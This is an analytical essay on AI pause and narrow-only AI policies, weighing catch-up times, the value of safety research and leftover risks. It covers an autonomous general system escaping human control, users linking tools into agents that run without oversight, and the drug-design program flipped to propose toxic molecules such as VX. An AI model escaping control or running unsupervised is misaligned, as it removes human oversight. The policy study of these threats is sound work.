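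A country that paused alone could not wait anything like ten years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI, and in it a rival six months behind overtakes a paused leader after about 12 months. That result is close to an assumption, because the model's calibration includes a 12-month catch-up time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also uses a lead of about a year, based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A longer pause would need the main rivals to take part and let others verify their compliance.

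Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. A government might enforce the pause with oppressive surveillance, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A narrow-only policy is particularly exposed to this last danger, because Aguirre expects makers of specialized tools to keep buying huge numbers of chips. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, a forbidden training run would cost one-sixteenth as much after a decade, and many more people could afford it.

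Gan examines whether waiting would reduce the risk. He separates the danger of running an existing AI system, which continues every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, and a pause removes only the danger of building. In his scenario, a company developing at full speed goes from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the company first devotes all its computing to safety research and then resumes development, it can reduce that chance to 8% and be delayed by no more than a year. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service because the company has less computing to serve them.

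The 8% depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan fits the amount of protection to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At the fitted value, halving the danger takes 2.9 months of safety research using all of a company's computing power, and the danger from the strongest system must be halved nearly six times to meet his limit on monthly risk. If research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both the risk within that limit and the delay within a year.

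The researchers in his scenario learn from a powerful general system that already exists. A strict ban on general models would leave researchers with much less to study, so the risk might fall very slowly. Under the looser policy, they could experiment on passive general models, though the results might not carry over to agents. Aguirre's option to build AGI later depends partly on continuing to build and study systems that resemble it.

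### Risks that remain with narrow AI

A narrow-only policy would remove the danger of an autonomous, general system escaping human control, if everyone obeyed it. People could still misuse specialized tools. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had taken a drug-design program that normally penalized toxic molecules and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, which would take skill and materials, but the program that proposed them was narrow by Aguirre's standard. Tools that design viruses could be more dangerous, because a virus can spread.

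A narrow-only policy would still leave militaries with narrow AI, including any that could find an enemy's nuclear submarines. Bostrom fears that specialized systems could bring new bioweapons and vast swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. He adds that well-aligned superintelligence could help people counter such threats. If so, a narrow-only policy gives up some protection as well as some benefits. Even a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to almost 10% over 50 years.

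Legal tools could also be combined into an agent. Aguirre expects the composite systems he favors to stay strictly controllable because people could monitor how the parts work together. But a user could link a planner, a coding tool and a web browser so that they run without asking anyone. Regulators would have to test the assembled system, and no company would have submitted it for approval if someone put it together at home.

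The looser policy is more exposed to this danger than the strict one because it allows a general model to be the planner, but it also keeps more of the benefits. Suppose general AI would double the value of the world, and the strict policy would keep half of that gain with a 1% risk of catastrophe. Its expected value would be 1.485 (0.99 × 1.5). If the looser policy kept 80% of the gain, it would be better as long as its risk of catastrophe was below 17.5%.
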